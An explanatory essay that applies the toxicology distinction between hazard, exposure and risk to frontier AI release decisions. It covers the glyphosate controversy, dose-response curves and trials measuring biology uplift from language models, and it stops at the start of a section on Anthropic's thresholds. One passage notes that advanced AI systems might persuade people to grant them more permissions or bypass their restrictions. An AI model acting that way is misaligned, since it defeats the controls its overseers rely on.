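# Hazard, exposure and risk in decisions to release frontier AI models

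## Hazard, exposure and risk, in toxicology and in AI

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. A hazard is the capacity of a substance to cause a given harm under some conditions. Exposure is people's contact with the substance, including who comes into contact with it, how much, how often and by what route. Risk is the probability and severity of that harm at a given exposure. Acid presents the same hazard in a sealed drum as in an open tank beside a walkway, but the open tank poses a much greater risk.

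AI developers face a similar decision. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into a computer network. A positive result shows that the model can help. How much harm follows depends on who gets the model, what it can access and how well the developer's precautions hold. The developer can change all of these without changing the model. The analogy's obvious weak point is that AI models, and the people who use and attack them, can change their behaviour in response to a test or a precaution, whereas a molecule behaves the same way whether or not a regulator is testing it.

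### The 1983 scheme

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. A later National Academies review of the report's framework, *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*, calls it the "Red Book". The committee considered whether federal agencies would handle cancer-causing chemicals better if a separate organisation did the science or if all of them followed uniform guidelines. It found different names in use for the same concepts, so it began by defining some terms. The report's chapter on these terms, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides risk assessment into four steps.

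Hazard identification determines whether contact with an agent can make a health condition, such as cancer or a birth defect, more common. It does not consider how much of the agent people actually encounter. In theory the answer is yes or no, but few chemicals have conclusive human data, so assessors usually ask instead whether the agent causes cancer in test animals. They also use evidence from cell tests and from the chemical's resemblance to known carcinogens.

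Dose-response assessment describes how the incidence of an effect changes with the dose, allowing for age, sex, lifestyle and other factors that alter the response. It usually requires extrapolating from the high doses used in animal experiments to the lower doses people are exposed to.

Exposure assessment measures or estimates the "intensity, frequency, and duration" of human contact with the agent. The substance may already be in the environment, or it may be a new one that a manufacturer wants to release, in which case the exposure is hypothetical. A full assessment also covers the route of exposure, the size and nature of the groups exposed, and the uncertainty in every estimate. Exposure depends a good deal on people's habits. In the committee's example, one person uses a solvent outdoors and another uses it in a small, badly ventilated room. Because exposure assessment examines how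 contact happens, it also helps regulators find possible controls and predict what each would achieve.

Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure assessments into an estimate of how much illness to expect under the stated conditions, and carries forward the uncertainties from the earlier steps. The committee thought this step needed no new scientific knowledge, though it does need judgement about how to add up groups of people with different sensitivities and exposures.

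Deciding how to act on the results falls outside all four steps. The committee called this risk management, which involves comparing possible regulatory actions and choosing one in light of political, social, economic and engineering considerations. The choice requires value judgements, for instance about how much risk is acceptable and what costs of control are reasonable. The committee accepted that assessors could not keep policy out of their science altogether, since gaps in the data force them to choose among defensible assumptions, some more cautious than others. It asked them to make those choices explicit. It also warned that letting a substance's economic importance influence the assessment would seriously damage the integrity of the process. That warning is relevant to AI, where the company that tests a model usually also sells it.

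The committee gave two reasons why an assessment might stop after hazard identification. The first is that the assessors find no adverse effect, in which case the agency drops the chemical until new data appear. The second is that the agency decides to act on the hazard alone, as a matter of policy or because a statute requires it. The committee's example was the Delaney clause in US food law, which envisaged outright bans on products once an agency had affirmed a cancer hazard. Under such a law, the agency doesn't need to know how much of the additive people eat. Some bodies still classify carcinogens purely by hazard. Acting on hazard alone is a policy choice that the 1983 scheme allows, though it has its own drawbacks. An AI developer can make the same choice by withholding a model because of what the model can do.

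Stopping on a negative finding is safe only if the test would have detected the effect. The National Academies committee described relying on negative animal data as the less cautious course, particularly when the test has low sensitivity. AI testing has the same problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it will have in use. Drawing out a model's full capability is called elicitation, and a model that fails a test with poor elicitation may still be dangerous.

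### What goes into a release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to add protections, restrict access, delay a release or investigate further.

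What a model can do in practice also depends on its environment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems and what could prevent it, defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has available. Examples include internet access and the ability to run code or send instructions to other AI systems. A model may be able to write a persuasive email but unable to send it because nobody has connected it to a mail server.

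The playbook distinguishes affordances from permissions, which determine what the system is authorized to do with the things it can reach. An AI system might be able to open a social media site and read its posts without having permission to publish any. The distinction is useful to an engineer configuring a system. For release decisions, it is more convenient to define affordances broadly, to include tools, permissions, network access, budget and surroundings, because a developer grants or withholds them together.

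Safeguards are measures that reduce harmful use of a model or harmful actions by it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a second, smaller model that screens requests and answers), monitor how people use the service, or check users' identities.

Access comes in roughly four levels. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, whether or not it is later released. In a release to vetted partners, people or organisations that the company has checked can use the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, since a security team looking for flaws in its own software may need help that a public service would refuse. A public service lets anyone with an account send requests to a model running on computers the company controls or rents. An open-weight release publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so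 anyone can download, run and modify it. At the first three levels, the company can quickly cut off a user or add a classifier after release. It can't do either for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and anyone who has a copy can train it to stop refusing requests.

The levels are a simplification, because a company can run several at once and a deployment with more users does not always give the model more affordances. Internal deployment may involve a few thousand people but give the model access to the company's code and computing clusters, which no member of the public would get.

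### Mapping the steps onto a release

| Step | For a chemical | For an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the substance cause this harm? | Can the model do this harm, or help someone do it? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the incidence of harm change with the dose? | How much does an attacker's chance of success rise with more, or better, help from the model? |
| Exposure assessment | Who meets the substance, how much, how often and by what route? | Who can use the model, with which affordances and behind which safeguards? |
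| Risk characterisation | How many cases to expect, and how sure is the estimate? | How many harmful events to expect, how severe, and how sure is the estimate? |
| Risk management (a separate decision) | Permit, limit or ban? | Withhold, restrict, release behind safeguards, or publish the weights? |

Published work supports some of these rows better than others. The definitions of hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Feakins and colleagues apply both definitions to frontier AI, and Ziosi and colleagues base their review on the same guide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) derives its definition of AI risk from the guide, as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse combined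 with the potential severity of their outcomes.

Treating a model's capability as the hazard also has a precedent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out one chain in which the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The chain starts at the capability because the capability is dual-use. The same knowledge of biology serves medical research and weapons development. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective, and usage varies. Feakins and colleagues, in their worked example, classify the same capabilities as "hazardous events", although a capability is not an event. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*,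 had already complained that writers on AI used "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

How these terms are applied to AI matters because developers test capabilities far more than anything else. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities (a propensity is how likely a model is to take a harmful action unasked) and cover affordances and deployment context less systematically. They write that capability assessments "alone cannot express risk". Much of the industry's effort has gone into the first step of the 1983 framework, hazard identification.

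The exposure row has partial precedents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* contrasts intrinsic factors (capabilities and propensities) with extrinsic ones (deployment context, affordances and permissions). One of its examples compares two military AI systems with different stakes, one that only transcribes archive documents and one that works inside a targeting system. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a long list of possible sources of systemic risk. Besides capabilities, the list includes tool access, release strategy, the number of users, the ease of removing guardrails, and the number and motivation of malicious actors. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the code as obliging developers to look beyond capabilities. The code contains the elements of an exposure assessment,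 though it puts them under the same heading as capabilities.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes the terms hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response from climate science, and uses "exposure" to mean whatever the hazard might affect. The word ordinarily has the same sense in toxicology, where the person who breathes the solvent is the one who falls ill. When AI is misused, however, the person who comes into contact with the model is the attacker, and the victims may never have used it. An exposure assessment for a release therefore has to trace how the capability could reach people who would misuse it, which is more like asking who can buy a poison than who has breathed one.

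The rest of the mapping is a reconstruction, including the dose-response row, the reading of exposure as attackers' access, and the arrangement into a sequence of four steps. It does not fit neatly in at least one place. Affordances belong under exposure because the developer grants them, but they also affect the results of capability tests. For example, a model with a code interpreter may pass a test that it fails without one. A report of a hazard finding therefore has to include the affordances the model had during the test.

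Khlaaf saw a larger obstacle: nobody had defined the conditions under which a general-purpose model is supposed to operate. Without that definition, the model has too many possible applications, and so too many possible risks, to assess. Khlaaf proposed borrowing a concept from automated driving, the "operational design domain", which describes the specific conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. Documenting the users, tools and safeguards for a level of access partly defines those conditions for a release.

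### A formula for comparing releases

A short formula makes the separation easier to work with. Like the table, it is a reconstruction, and it is deliberately crude:

Expected extra harmful events = N × m × s × u

N is the number of users, and m is the share of them who attempt the harm in question over a fixed period, such as a year. s is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt. u is the uplift, the increase in a person's probability of success with the model compared with what the same person could have managed without it. Uplift captures the hazard and the dose-response relation, while the other three terms describe exposure. Risk characterisation consists of multiplying all four terms.

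The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a public service has ten million users and one in a million of them attempts the harm each year (m = 0.000001), which makes ten attackers. If the safeguards fail one time in ten (s = 0.1), one attacker on average gets help from the model. If that help adds two percentage points to the chance of success (u = 0.02), the expected number of extra events is 0.02 a year, or about one every fifty years at these rates.

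Now suppose the developer gives the same model to 5,000 vetted users and switches the safeguards off, so that s = 1, with m and u as before. The expected number of attackers is 0.005 and the expected number of extra events is 0.0001. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the expected harm from the release without safeguards is 1/200 of that from the other release.

That advantage is fragile. The restricted programme would lose its advantage over the public one if m among the vetted users were 0.0002 instead of 0.000001. Among 5,000 users, that is one malicious person, who could get through the vetting or steal a vetted account.

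A risk estimate needs a measure of severity as well as an expected count. Two releases may both have an expected count of 0.02 when the event is the theft of a small firm's records in one case and an epidemic in the other. Multiplying the count by severity works in most cases but fails at the extreme because, as Feakins and colleagues remark, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity term infinite. They avoid this problem by using a principle from British safety regulation, under which the owner of a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" but need not calculate the product.

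The value of u depends on what the model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers measure "marginal risk", the difference a model makes, against various baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If a developer always compares a model with its predecessor, ten releases that each add 0.02 together add 0.2, even though no single release looked alarming.

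The formula as written describes misuse by people. It can also describe harm that a model does unasked if N is the number of tasks instead of users, m is the model's propensity to take a harmful action, s is the chance that monitoring and other controls fail to stop the action, and u is the chance that the action then succeeds.

Multiplying four averages assumes that the terms are independent, meaning that the value of one doesn't help predict the others. Suppose one of the ten invented attackers is skilled enough to beat the safeguards every time and the other nine never manage it. The average s is still 0.1. If the average u also stays at 0.02, the ten individual values of u add up to 0.2. If all of that uplift goes to the skilled attacker, the expected number of extra events is 0.2, ten times the formula's answer. If the skilled attacker already knows everything the model could supply,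 the expected number is zero, even though the four averages are the same in both cases.

Toxicologists face the problem of interacting hazards when they assess mixtures. The National Academies committee gave the example of cigarette smoke and asbestos, which together cause far more cancer than the data on either alone would suggest. It noted that assessors often ignored such interactions because they lacked data. AI risk modellers have no settled method for handling interactions either, and Ziosi and colleagues list capturing interdependencies among their open problems. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical framework for estimating AI risk over time, approximates total risk as the sum of three parts, for data, hardware and models, but explicitly makes no claim that the parts are causally independent. The framework includes any interactions in the three parts through its rating and calibration procedure.

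With AI, a change in one term can also change another over time. A model that offers more uplift is more attractive to attackers, so m may rise with u. Attackers who learn how a safeguard works get better at beating it, which raises s. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also raises the possibility that much more advanced systems could persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or bypass their restrictions without help. Exposure would then depend partly on the capability the restrictions were meant to contain.

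## Glyphosate: a hazard finding and a risk finding on one herbicide

Glyphosate is the weedkilling ingredient in Roundup, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first approved for sale in 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on pesticides, concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan also hold that it is not a likely carcinogen, according to the US Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a ruling on Roundup's label.

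IARC and the regulators asked different questions about glyphosate, but they also disagreed about the hazard itself. The common explanation that they could both be right, because IARC assessed the hazard and the regulators assessed the risk, is therefore only partly true.

### What an IARC group means

In the preamble to its Monographs series, IARC (2019) makes the usual distinction between hazard and risk. The Monographs identify agents "capable of causing cancer" and leave risk estimates to others. For each volume, a working group of outside experts meets for about eight days and reviews studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and mechanistic evidence of how an agent might cause cancer, for instance by damaging DNA. The experts then put the agent in one of four groups.

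| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else |

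IARC's experts put glyphosate in Group 2A because they found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and limited evidence in people, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. "Limited" evidence in people means that studies found a credible association with cancer but could not rule out chance, bias or some other cause. The experts also judged the mechanistic evidence strong.

The groups rank agents by the strength of the evidence and don't indicate potency (how much cancer a given dose causes) or the risk at current exposures. IARC notes that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance. In late 2025 its experts put two more herbicides, atrazine and alachlor, in Group 2A alongside glyphosate, but the shared label doesn't show which of the three is most dangerous to a farmer. Group 3 often means that researchers haven't done enough studies, so it isn't a finding of safety.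 IARC may have added to the confusion by describing its work as the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in the title of the series until 2019.

The edition of the preamble in force in 2015 justified naming a hazard even when the risk looks low, on the grounds that new uses or unforeseen exposures could make the risk much higher. Glyphosate shows how this can happen. In 1996 seed companies introduced crops that tolerate it, which let farmers spray whole fields during the growing season. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook estimated in 2016 that worldwide use had risen almost fifteenfold since then. A sound hazard finding from the early 1990s would still have applied a decade or two later, even though an exposure estimate from the same period would have been badly out of date.

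The current preamble gives a different reason. Many people may already be exposed to an agent at low levels, and in many populations nobody has measured that exposure. Even a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million amounts to 300 cases among 300 million people.

### Two sources of disagreement

IARC and another expert group within the World Health Organization's system asked different questions about glyphosate. In May 2016, a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. That conclusion covers only the amounts people eat. It is compatible with IARC's finding, because a substance could cause cancer in someone who sprays it for decades and still present no appreciable risk to someone who eats traces of it in bread.

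EFSA's conclusion is harder to reconcile with IARC's. EFSA did assess exposure, and it set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. But it also disagreed with IARC on the question they both assessed, concluding that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*.

One reason is that the agencies used different evidence. IARC's experts rely on openly available studies, while EFSA also had unpublished studies that pesticide companies had submitted to regulators. EFSA's conclusion concerned glyphosate alone, but IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, whose other ingredients may have their own effects.

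The agencies also weighed the same evidence differently, particularly the mouse studies. IARC's experts gave weight to statistical trends in which certain tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA objected that direct comparisons between dosed and undosed mice showed no significant difference.

An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a laboratory has four groups of 50 mice and gives them no dose, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose of a chemical. It finds 0, 0, 1 and 3 kidney tumours. A pairwise test compares the high-dose group with the undosed group. If three tumours fell at random among those 100 mice, all three would be in the high-dose group about 12% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation. A trend test uses all four groups. If four tumours fell at random among the 200 mice, they would lean at least this far towards the higher doses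 only about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the same experiment gives a negative pairwise test and a positive trend test.

EFSA also discounted the tumours because they were inconsistent across studies, tended to appear only at very high doses, and in some cases occurred at rates within the range that laboratories had seen in undosed animals in earlier experiments. IARC is stricter about this last reason. Its preamble advises assessors generally not to use animals from other studies to dismiss tumours that are significantly more common than in the study's own undosed animals. The argument about high doses partly reflects the difference between hazard and risk. A tumour that appears only at a very high dose still counts towards a finding that the substance can cause cancer under some conditions, but it matters less to someone who will never encounter that dose.

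Three preprints from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), released in November 2026, suggest that how the evidence is weighed matters a good deal. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the NIH researchers reviewed the same existing research as the EPA but used different protocols to assess it. They found strong evidence of cancer in animals. The human studies were less consistent, though the researchers noted positive associations with cancers such as non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The Center is a campaign group that accuses the EPA of favouring industry, so its account of the EPA's motives deserves some caution. But if its description of the reviews is accurate, neither the distinction between hazard and risk nor a difference in the available data can explain the disagreement.

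### Laws based on hazard and laws based on risk

The legal effects of a hazard finding vary widely from place to place. IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, and its groups have no legal force in the EU, where the European Chemicals Agency applies a separate classification. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones (usually based on animal studies) and 2 for suspected ones.

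Under the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation, the European Commission cannot normally approve an active substance in the top two categories, 1A and 1B, unless human exposure is negligible, for example because the product is used in a closed system. A separate exception allows some of these substances for a limited time when farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to crops. The equivalent rule for substances that can cause heritable mutations has no exception for negligible exposure.

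This is hazard-based law, like the Delaney clause. Nobody can spray a field under conditions that exclude contact with people, so a 1B classification would probably have ended glyphosate's normal approval, however little people absorbed. The Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee concluded in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the Commission renewed the approval after each opinion. The arguments about mouse tumours had large commercial consequences in Europe because approval depended on the classification.

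American pesticide law is mostly risk-based. To register a pesticide, the EPA must conclude that it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects" on health or the environment. The U.S. Supreme Court has explained that the statute's definition of unreasonable risk considers the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. Under that standard, the EPA could in principle register a substance that causes cancer at high doses if exposure in use was low enough and the benefits were large.

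Under hazard-based law, the regulator does not have to rely on an exposure estimate that may prove wrong, or on farmers wearing gloves or following the label. But the law can remove a useful product from the market even if its actual risk is small. It also leaves little room for gradation, since substances in category 1B are restricted and those in category 2 are not, even if the evidence differs by a single study. Proposed caps on the capability of AI models, regardless of who has access to them, would work similarly.

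### Unequal dangers in one group

Many toxicologists think classification by hazard alone is a mistake. Alan Boobis and nine colleagues argued in 2016 that both the IARC and EU schemes rest on an outdated 1970s idea that chemicals are either carcinogens or non-carcinogens. They objected that the schemes ignore potency and group together agents that cause cancer in very different ways, so that processed meat shares IARC's Group 1 with mustard gas. They warned that such labels cause needless health scares, drive useful products off the market and divert public money into unnecessary research. They wanted assessors to combine hazard with dose and exposure before giving the public a verdict.

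Agents in Group 1 differ greatly in the risk they pose. When IARC added processed meat to the group in 2015, it cited estimates that diets high in such meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from smoking. These totals describe risk because they depend on how many people are exposed, how much they consume and how potent each agent is, none of which the group label indicates.

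IARC (2025) made a similar comparison in a newsletter article on hazard and risk. The article does not mention the critics, but it is relevant to their complaint. Smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing, but risk assessments show that long-term smoking is much more likely to cause cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat. IARC gives this difference as a reason to do both kinds of assessment, often starting with hazard identification and then using a risk assessment to guide practical decisions such as workplace exposure limits.

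This is a good defence of what IARC means by its groups, but a less convincing answer to the complaint about their effects, because IARC accepts that people can easily misunderstand the difference between hazard and risk. The toxicologists' objection is strongest against laws that ban substances based on their category alone, since nobody may ever assess the risk. Putting unequal dangers in one group does much less harm when a regulator goes on to examine dose and exposure.

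### Regulators and courts up to late 2026

The US EPA reviewed glyphosate again after IARC's finding and in 2020 repeated its view that the herbicide was not likely to cause cancer. A federal appeals court vacated that decision in 2022, partly because the EPA had departed from its own guidelines for assessing cancer. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the EPA expects to complete an updated risk assessment early in 2027. In September 2026 the EPA agreed to coordinate research with the Department of Health and Human Services, though *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the EPA alone will still decide on registration.

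John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, sued its maker, Monsanto, for failing to warn of a cancer risk. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by seven votes to two, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. The majority held that federal law requires Monsanto to use the EPA-approved label, which has no cancer warning, and bars states from requiring a different one. The two dissenting justices thought Missouri's duty to warn matched a duty already in the federal statute. Whitehurst and Lieb (2026) reported in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* that the ruling blocks thousands of similar claims.

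The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023. It later rejected a request from campaign groups to review that decision, according to Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice*. Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups challenging the renewal in court, reports in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the EU's General Court heard the case in April 2026 and had not ruled by October 30. The same court had already found that the Commission was wrong to refuse to review an earlier, temporary extension, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in November 2025. That judgment concerned who was responsible for delays in the renewal procedure and did not settle the scientific dispute. The Aurelia Stiftung, the foundation that won that case, sued again in September 2026, complaining in APA-OTS's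 *Glyphosat* (2026) that the Commission had not carried out the judgment.

The European Parliament is also considering whether to allow pesticide approvals with no expiry date. It has postponed the vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), which also reports that 52 scientific and medical organisations had warned of the health risks. An expiry date forces regulators to reassess both hazard and exposure, even if nobody has raised a concern.

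### Two ways to misread the findings

People can mistake a hazard finding for a risk estimate. "Probably carcinogenic" does not mean that someone who uses glyphosate will probably get cancer, or even that their risk is high. People make the same error about AI when they treat a successful capability test as a forecast of attacks.

The opposite error is to treat low exposure as proof that there is no hazard. The 2016 finding about diet offers little reassurance to a farm worker who sprays glyphosate every season. Exposure can also fall without any change in the hazard. Monsanto has phased out glyphosate in the Roundup it sells for home use, so American gardeners will encounter less of it, but this does not change whether the chemical can cause cancer. Similarly, when a developer restricts an AI model to vetted partners and later opens it to the public, exposure rises but the model's hazard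 stays the same.

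## Biology trials: what dose and response mean for a model

IARC's finding on glyphosate does not establish how much of the chemical would harm someone. Toxicologists answer that question with a dose-response curve. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI models. They give one group a model and another only the internet, set both the same biology task, and compare the results. In the largest public trial in a working laboratory, 153 novices took part over eight weeks, and those with models finished the main tasks no more often than those without. How reassuring this result is depends on what "dose" and "response" mean for a model, and on what effect a trial of that size could have detected.

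### Estimating risk below the tested doses

Regulators traditionally start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level when setting a safety limit. This is the highest dose in a study at which researchers saw no significant harm compared with undosed animals. Regulators divide it by uncertainty factors, typically ten because people may be more sensitive than the test animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. EFSA set its acceptable daily intake for glyphosate this way, dividing the level in pregnant rabbits, 50 milligrams per kilogram, by 100 to get 0.5.

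This method tends to produce a higher "safe" dose when the study is small, because researchers with ten animals at each dose can easily miss an effect that they would have seen with a hundred. The benchmark dose corrects for this. Assessors fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose at which the effect becomes more common by a chosen amount, often 10%. To be cautious, they then use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. A small study has a wider interval, so it leads to a stricter limit.

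Assessors have to guess the shape of the dose-response curve below the tested doses. A threshold model assumes no effect below a certain dose. A linear no-threshold model assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. Regulators often use the linear model for radiation and for chemicals that damage DNA directly.

The choice of dose-response curve can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in 10% of mice at the highest dose, and that people get a thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, one person in 10,000 gets a tumour. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, one in ten million does, and if there is a threshold between the two doses, nobody does. Among 300 million people, that means 30,000 cases, 30 cases or none. Yet the curves would be hard to distinguish by experiment. At half the top dose,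 the expected number of tumours among 50 mice is 2.5 for the first curve and 1.25 for the second.

In 1983, the National Academies committee showed five curves fitted to one experiment on mice with benzopyrene, a carcinogen found in tar and smoke. The curves fitted the data about equally well but diverged below the tested doses. The committee thought biology could narrow the choice, since hardly anyone could imagine a mechanism for the curve with the highest risk at low doses. A larger experiment would help much less. The largest on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers had aimed only to measure the dose that causes a 1% rise in tumours, but regulators often worry about smaller risks, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

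When analysts replotted that study's data on a finer scale, they found that bladder tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. The earlier plot had seemed to show a threshold. The committee added that a population may have no single threshold even if every individual has one, because individuals differ.

### Choosing a dose and a response

An AI model has no obvious unit of dose. Dose could mean the amount of help a person receives, measured in hours of use or in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), or it could mean the number of people who use the model. The user's skill is more like age or sex in a chemical study than like a dose, because it changes the response to a given amount of help. The model's ability corresponds to potency, since an hour with a strong model may help more than a week with a weak one.

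Each choice gives a different curve. If the dose is the number of users, the formula N × m × s × u gives a straight line through zero as long as the other terms stay fixed. Ten times as many users means ten times as many expected harmful events, and no number of users is entirely safe. If the dose is tokens, the curve may level off early, because longer output won't supply information the model lacks. It may also keep rising, as it does in some hacking tests with larger token budgets. If the horizontal axis is skill, the curve may rise and then fall, because complete novices can't tell good advice from bad and leading experts hardly need advice.

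Researchers also choose what to measure as the response. They have counted correct answers, errors in written plans, completed laboratory tasks and completed sequences of tasks. A model can have a large effect on one of these measures and none on another.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 153 novices. The researchers recruited people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use models, they randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The model group could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.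 The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could add without that safeguard.

The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks were pipetting small volumes accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers supplied the materials and stated the goals, but gave no protocols or technical help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

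The main test was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with models, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | −8.6 to +16.9 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 | 0.059 |
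| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 | 0.290 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. None of the results in the table meets the usual 5% standard. The result for growing cells comes close, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding and 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the difference in that task was larger and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

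The trial was too small for successes this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median predictions, 12% without models and 27% with them, were also too high. The virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30% and 40%.

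Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect was positive. They also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the model group than of the control group got that far, as a share of each group. So the models probably helped somewhat, mostly by getting people started and further through the tasks.

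The trial is also a rough test of tokens as a dose. Participants used from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation, but the evidence is fairly weak because participants chose their own dose. Those who struggled may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit. The interval around the estimate also includes more than a doubling of the odds of success for a typical difference in use. A better test would assign token budgets at random.

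### Larger effects at a computer

The effect was much larger when the response measured was work at a computer rather than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were right more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline 4.16-fold gain appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The effect varied by task. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without, but on a set of long virology problems the group without models scored slightly higher.

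Two earlier studies found that models had little effect on planning. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4, an older model, and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without models. The review suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and tasks, so the difference in results doesn't isolate the effect of physical work.

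### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this kind of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, defines both thresholds.

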